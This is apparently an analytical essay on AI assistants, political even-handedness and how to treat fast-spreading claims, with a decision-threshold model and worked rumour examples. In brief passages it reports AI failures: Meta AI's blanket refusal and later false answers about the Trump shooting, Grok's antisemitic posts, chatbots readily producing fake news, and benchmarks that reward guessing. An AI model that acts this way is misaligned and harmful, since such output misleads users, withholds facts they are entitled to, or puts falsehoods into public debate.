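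Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. For even-handedness, it checked whether the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported with evidence. It also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. Anthropic scored six models on all three measures, and the text of its post gives the full set of figures for four of them:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
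|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, at 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The scores aren't entirely comparable, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Gemini did well without such instructions, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with them.

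Anthropic graded its own models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could have biased the results, so it repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on Claude favouring itself, but weaker evidence that the graders were right, because two models trained on similar text may miss the same kinds of bias.

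The test also covered mainly US politics and examined only single replies to short requests. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures could give quite different results.

### Why even-handedness is not accuracy

Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its ideals for political conversations, but none of the three scores measures it. Testing for even-handedness involves comparing two answers with each other, without checking either against the facts.

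Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, and another asks for an essay arguing that it did not. A model would do well on even-handedness if it wrote two equally polished essays, and badly if it corrected the first user and helped the second. Yet the first approach would require an essay that misleads its readers, while the second would produce only true statements. If the evidence is lopsided, a model can make both essays look equally well supported only by exaggerating one case or weakening the other.

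Correcting false claims could lower a model's score considerably. If one side of the argument were false in ten of every 100 pairs, and a model lost all credit whenever it corrected the falsehood, it could score at most 90%, while a model that would argue for anything could score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its pairs have a false side, so readers can't tell from its results whether GPT-5's lower score came from bias, from correcting false claims or from something else.

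The method works much better for disputes over values. Someone who wants a case for or against requiring photo identification at the polls can reasonably expect the same quality of help either way.

### Government rules and other developers

On 23 July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

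In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order covers government purchases and doesn't directly regulate the assistants the public uses, though a company may prefer to train one model for both.

The first principle closely resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic already ask of their models. The second is harder to apply fairly because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and none from the political right. An official could therefore enforce neutrality only against left-leaning answers.

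Google's guidelines for its Gemini app warn against inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Few political falsehoods fit that description. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has published some of the standing instructions it gives its model, Grok. In July 2025 the company was instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the second instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X.

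### Whether the rules mention spread

None of these rules tells a model to treat a claim differently because it is spreading widely or quickly:

| Rules | Does spread count? | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | No, though a view's "level of acceptance" affects how much attention it gets | Evidence, the cost of errors, and whether a political message targets a group |
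| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Not among the reported changes | Objectivity by default, honesty and foreseeable harm |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | No, though the number of people a reply could harm matters | Evidence, calibrated confidence and harm |
| US executive order, July 2025 | No | Truthfulness, stated uncertainty and neutrality |
| Google's guidelines for Gemini | No | Serious harm from inaccuracies |
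| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | No | Whether a claim is well substantiated |

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. It argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for everyone who uses them. The argument is about obeying instructions, so OpenAI could still add an explicit rule about fast-spreading claims. But it suggests that, without such a rule, OpenAI would not want a model to slant its answers because the model had concluded that a rumour was bad for society.

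## Whether an assistant should treat fast-spreading claims differently

None of the published rules for assistants tells a model to consider how fast a claim is spreading. Developers could add such a rule, and there are four main positions on whether they should.

One position is that an assistant should demand more evidence before it repeats a viral political claim. Meta did something similar in July 2024, when it stopped its assistant, Meta AI, from answering questions about the attempt to kill Donald Trump. Another position is that only the evidence for a claim should count, which is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude. Fact-checkers often use a claim's spread to decide what to check first, but not what to believe, and developers could do the same. Some critics question whether a developer has the right to make judgements for everyone, which might suggest leaving contested claims to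 users.

### When a claim is likely enough to assert

Suppose an assistant puts the probability that a claim is true at p. Let F be the cost of asserting a falsehood and W the cost of withholding a truth. On average, asserting the claim costs (1 − p) × F and withholding it costs p × W. Asserting it is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + W)

If asserting a falsehood is four times as bad as withholding a truth, F is 4, W is 1 and the threshold is 0.80. At a probability of 0.85, the expected harm is 0.60 from asserting the claim and 0.85 from withholding it, so the assistant should assert it. At 0.75, the expected harms are 1.00 and 0.75, so the assistant should withhold the claim.

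*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same threshold for testing models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 80% confident, because a wrong answer would lose four points, a right one would earn one and "I don't know" would score zero. Nine of the ten popular tests listed in the paper instead mark answers only as right or wrong, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be teaching them to assert claims even when those claims have little chance of being true.

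Calling a claim false is an assertion, just as calling it true is, and needs its own justification. With the same threshold in both directions, an assistant would call a claim true if its probability of being true were above 0.80 and false if it were below 0.20. In between, it would withhold judgment and explain what people know so far and what evidence is missing.

The penalties of 4 and 1 are illustrative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that penalties should ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, application and users.

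### What a higher bar for viral claims would change

If people pass on false answers 1.7 times as much as true ones, and the harm grows in proportion, F rises from 4 to 6.8. The threshold then rises to 6.8 / 7.8, or about 0.87.

Raising F from 4 to 6.8 would change the assistant's answer only for claims with a probability of being true between 0.80 and 0.87. Of 100 such claims, about 83 would be true and 17 false. Withholding them all would lose 83 units of benefit from the true claims. It would avoid 68 units of harm from the false ones if F were 4, but 116 if F were 6.8. The case for withholding these claims therefore depends entirely on multiplying F by 1.7.

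In their 2018 study of Twitter, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that being false raised the odds of a retweet by a factor of about 1.7. Nobody appears to have measured whether people share an assistant's false answers more than its true ones, though they do share some answers. *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, describes X users citing answers supposedly from Meta AI and Grok to support conspiracy theories about the shooting. It didn't measure how often others reshared them.

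Other Twitter figures would give quite different thresholds:

| Basis for the multiplier | Multiplier | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets of tweets that volunteers checked | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| No difference between true and false | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Odds of a retweet in the 2018 study | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.87 |
| Average cascade size in the 2018 study | About 5 | 20 | 0.95 |

Multiplying all of F also overstates the effect, because a false answer can harm the person who asked even if they never share it. If half the harm falls on that person and half comes from sharing, F rises only to 5.4 and the threshold to 0.84.

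A model might not be able to follow a distinction as fine as the one between 0.80 and 0.87. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, kept answering questions until its confidence fell to about 39%. It switched from answering to abstaining gradually, over roughly 18 percentage points, which is much wider than that seven-point gap. When researchers gave it an explicit threshold, it followed the instruction only partly.

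Most assistants can't see how fast a claim is spreading. If they could, people might exploit a rule that depended on speed. Someone who wanted assistants to stop confirming a damaging true story could buy reshares for it.

### Why the number of users does not raise the threshold

An assistant may answer millions of people, so it might seem to need stronger evidence than a person who speaks to a few friends. But if n people ask about the same claim, asserting a falsehood costs n × F and withholding a truth costs n × W. The threshold is therefore

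nF / (nF + nW) = F / (F + W)

With a million users and the original harm per user, the ratio is 4,000,000 / 5,000,000, which is still 0.80. A larger audience multiplies the harm of giving a wrong answer and the harm of withholding a right one by the same factor.

Scale could still matter if giving everyone the same error at once is worse than making scattered errors. Suppose a million people ask about a claim and the assistant has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If its errors are independent, it misleads about 100,000 people. If it gives everyone the same answer, it has a 90% chance of misleading nobody and a 10% chance of misleading all million. The expected number of people misled is 100,000 either way. But if harm grows with the square of that number, the shared error is ten times as bad on average.

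Harm might grow this way before a close election, when misleading many voters could change the winner but misleading a few would not. People who have all received the same wrong answer also can't correct one another. But withholding a true warning from everyone at once could be especially harmful too. If both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold again stays the same. If giving everyone the same error doubled F to 8 and left W at 1, the threshold would rise to 0.89.

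Anthropic says that because Claude operates at scale, errors it makes when acting on its own judgement can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. But a shared factual error is easier to correct in one respect, since the developer can fix it for everyone by changing one model.

Asking another company's assistant may not provide an independent second opinion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

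The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the same outcome from every forecast. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is wrong in the same direction, even if the models made them independently. Spiro found no evidence that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

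If assistants learn from one another, errors could also spread among them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which one AI system reports something as news and others absorb and repeat it.

### Letting only the evidence count

Even if only evidence should matter, developers have to decide what counts as evidence. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. In the "Platonic" approach, an assistant judges an argument by its logic and evidence and ignores who is making it. In the "Liberal" approach, which Loi prefers, the source can also count when the assistant can't check a claim directly.

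A statement against the speaker's own interests may deserve extra trust. When Eric Tucker conceded that the buses he had photographed in Austin were probably there for a conference, he undermined his own viral tweet. His concession was therefore stronger evidence than the same statement would have been from someone who already disliked the tweet.

Loi's argument is about sources, but similar reasoning applies to reshares. Most people who reshare a claim have no independent knowledge of it. The 16,000 or so Twitter shares of Tucker's claim repeated one man's guess, so they were not 16,000 independent reports. But if thousands of people in the Philippines separately posted that a wave had hit their town, their posts would be excellent evidence of a tsunami.

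Boudry argues that falsehoods spread in spite of being false. If so, the wide spread of a claim mainly shows that it is appealing. It can still be weak evidence about whether the claim is true, but whether it counts for or against the claim depends on the sample, as the calculations with Bayes' rule showed.

Telling a model to consider only evidence doesn't guarantee that it will do so fairly. Loi describes an experiment in which models rated identical arguments attributed to different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 with the CODEPINK attribution and 0.72 with the College Republicans one.

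Loi interprets the results to mean that the models' judgements about the source affected their scores for the argument itself. Every version of the experiment named a source, so it can't show whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it. Loi recommends that models separately assess the argument, the source's credibility and whether the source really said it.

### Checking widespread claims first

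The number of users who ask about a claim affects how much effort it deserves, though it doesn't change the threshold. An assistant that asserts a claim at a probability of 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.60 per user. A perfect fact-check would prevent a loss of at most 60 units if 100 people asked, but 600,000 if a million did, and it would take about the same effort in both cases.

In Meta's fact-checking programme, which the company ended in the United States in 2025, a post's popularity could help it get checked, but the verdict depended on evidence. According to PolitiFact, Meta brought content to fact-checkers' attention, and they used their own editorial standards to choose which trending claims to check. Meta then showed posts that the fact-checkers found false or misleading to fewer people.

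When developers decide which claims to check, the number of people asking the assistant about a claim is a better guide than the number resharing it. Developers should also consider how often the assistant gets the claim wrong. If a million people ask about one rumour and the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, it gives 20,000 wrong answers. If 50,000 people ask about an obscure rumour and the assistant is wrong 60% of the time, it gives 30,000. Assistants seem to be especially unreliable on obscure subjects with few good sources, so a developer that checked only the most viral claims would miss some of the worst errors.

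Full Fact's trial gives some evidence that published fact-checks improve answers. Every model that had called the fake Ryanair picture real gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. But on six stories, at least one model still made an error after publication. In one case, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

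OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels, which don't represent what most users see. Google said its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But it ran those tests after Full Fact contacted it, so they don't show what users would have seen on the website when the claims were new.

### Leaving contested claims to users

The argument for leaving contested claims to users is about legitimacy. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, ask who should write the values of an assistant used worldwide. They counted 17 outside commenters on Claude's constitution and found that all were based in the United States or Europe, almost all were men, and none was a human rights expert. They object that Anthropic describes Claude's values without explaining how other people could challenge or revise them.

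Wimmer and colleagues don't propose that assistants stay neutral on contested facts, and their argument doesn't require it. Whether voters should have to show photo identification depends partly on values, and a small group at one company has no special authority to settle it, but who hired the Austin buses is a question of fact. If assistants withheld facts whenever the public disputed them, people could suppress any fact by disputing it loudly.

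Presenting both sides also requires judgement, since an assistant has to choose which claims to include and how much space to give them. Uncertain replies can mislead people, as the headline experiment showed. If an assistant declines to judge a claim, users may turn to search engines, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's test.

Developers can still leave users plenty of room to judge for themselves. Loi recommends that assistants show where their claims come from and represent disagreements fairly. Users could then check an answer, and the assistant would not have to hide its assessment of the evidence.

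### Shocking news that is true

True news can be as novel and upsetting as false news. When a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024, accurate reports of the shooting were surprising, frightening and political, and they spread extremely fast. An assistant that distrusted claims with those features would have distrusted these reports.

In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024), Kaplan, then Meta's head of global policy, explains that the company had programmed Meta AI to give a generic reply to questions about the shooting because early information was so confused. Meta later updated the replies and admitted it should have done so sooner. In a small number of cases, Meta AI still gave wrong answers, including that the shooting hadn't happened.

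Meta's systems also put a fact-check label on a real photograph of Trump after the shooting. Fact-checkers had correctly labelled a doctored version in which the Secret Service agents appeared to smile, and the software treated the two as the same picture. Google had a similar problem when its search box offered no suggestions about the assassination attempt. PolitiFact investigated allegations that Google and Meta were hiding information about Trump. Kaplan denied that bias had caused Meta's mistakes but understood why people might suspect it.

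A supporter of the higher bar could reply that it is much less strict than Meta's silence. Thousands of people saw the shooting in person or watched it live, so the evidence would have passed a threshold of 0.87 within minutes.

That reply works well for events with many witnesses, but less well when early evidence is thin and people need to act. In an emergency, withholding a true warning may be as harmful as giving a false one. With both harms rated 4, the threshold would be 0.50, and multiplying F by 1.7 would raise it only to 0.63.

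### Verdicts that change

In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus and consultation with public health experts. Facebook no longer thought the evidence justified removing the claim, which could still have been false.

An assistant that had copied Facebook's verdict might have kept calling the claim debunked after Facebook changed its policy. Web pages from February 2021 would still have reported the old verdict, and a model could have learned from them. So an assistant should treat a fact-checker's or platform's verdict as evidence, but also look at the reasons for it and when it was made.

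Some reversals are unavoidable. If an assistant's assertions are 90% likely to be true on average, about one in ten should turn out to be wrong even if it judges the evidence perfectly. Waiting for certainty would avoid those errors but withhold the nine true answers. An assistant can reduce the harm from such errors by stating the date and basis of a recent verdict. It can also revise an answer more easily than a platform can restore the audience of a post it has removed.

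### Unequal effects on political groups

A rule can treat everyone alike and still affect one political group more than another. Mosleh and colleagues showed this in a 2024 *Nature* study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended Trump's supporters much more often than Biden's, but Trump's supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings of the sites. A neutral policy against misinformation would therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

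A higher bar for viral political claims could withhold more true claims from one party's supporters than from the other's. Suppose one party's supporters spread 200 claims that are each 80 to 87 percent likely to be true, and the other party's supporters spread 100 such claims. An assistant with a threshold above 87 percent would withhold all 300, including about 166 true claims from the first group and 83 from the second.

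Such a difference doesn't prove that the rule is biased. Making the numbers equal would require a weaker standard of evidence for one side. But the difference is still a drawback, and an untested figure borrowed from Twitter is a poor justification for it. Developers who adopt the stricter rule could at least measure how often it withholds true claims from each side, and publish the results.

### One rumour at three moments

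Suppose today's assistants had existed in November 2016, and someone asked one about the Austin buses within an hour of Tucker's tweet. The only evidence was three photographs and a guess. If that evidence gave the claim a 40% chance of being true, the assistant should have called it neither true nor false. It could have explained that the photographs showed parked buses, not protesters getting off them, and that nobody had yet reported who hired the buses. It could also have suggested asking the bus company or the organisers of nearby events.

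An assistant that treated the tweet's spread as evidence would have changed its answer without learning anything about the buses. If false posts are ten times as likely as true ones to go viral, the 40% probability that the claim is true falls to about 6%, low enough to call it false. If they are only 0.63 times as likely, the ratio for tweets that volunteers checked, the probability rises to 51%.

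Two days later, Tableau had confirmed that it hired the buses and Tucker had conceded the point. The assistant should then say plainly that the claim is false and explain what the buses were for. A check would be most useful at this stage, because many people would be asking about the claim and a search could still return websites that supported it.

Once the matter is settled, users may be more likely to mention the rumour as if it were true, for example by asking who paid for the protesters' buses. The assistant should correct the premise before answering. It should also distinguish the claim about the buses, which Tableau's statement contradicts, from the claim that somebody paid the protesters, for which nobody had offered proof. It doesn't need to bring up the rumour with users who haven't asked about it.

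A user might instead ask for ten posts saying that the protesters came on hired buses. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing persuasive text on request doesn't count as lying. Whether Claude should help depends on the possible harm. Most of it would fall on the posts' readers, who wouldn't know that an assistant had written the posts to order.

In the first hour, the assistant could write a post describing the buses and asking who had hired them, but it should decline to write one presenting the guess as fact. Ten posts in different voices would be worse than one, because readers might mistake them for ten independent witnesses. After Tableau's statement, the assistant should offer to write an accurate post instead.

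The figure of 1.7 is more relevant to these drafts than to private answers, because the drafts would become ordinary social media posts. But a false post can do harm even if it spreads no faster than a true one. Assistants can't yet be relied on to decline such requests. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) reports on an investigation in which leading chatbots still produced convincing fake news, and ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

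### When someone asks whether false stories spread faster

If a user asks an assistant whether false stories spread faster than true ones, a simple "yes" would be misleading, though that answer probably appears often in training text. An article in The Atlantic, to which Boudry was responding, suggested that falsehood "almost always" outperforms truth. Bourbon and Murimi also summarise the 2018 study as a finding about false and true information in general, without mentioning that fact-checkers had selected the stories.

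An assistant can confidently say that, in Twitter data up to 2016, stories that fact-checkers rated false reached more people than stories they rated true, especially in politics, but it should not say that false news generally spreads faster than true news, because results from other samples differ.

Because the question is about speed, the assistant should also mention the reanalysis by Juul and Ugander, without calling it a refutation. Juul and Ugander attribute the "structural and temporal differences" between true and false cascades almost entirely to the size of the cascades, in a passage that Bourbon and Murimi quote.

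Requiring stronger evidence for viral claims would not change this answer, because the narrow claim has enough evidence to meet the higher standard and the broad claim does not meet even the ordinary one. An assistant that left the matter to users might say that researchers disagree about whether false news spreads faster, which would hide how much they agree on. Few dispute that it spread faster in the 2018 data, and most of the disagreement is about how far that finding applies elsewhere.
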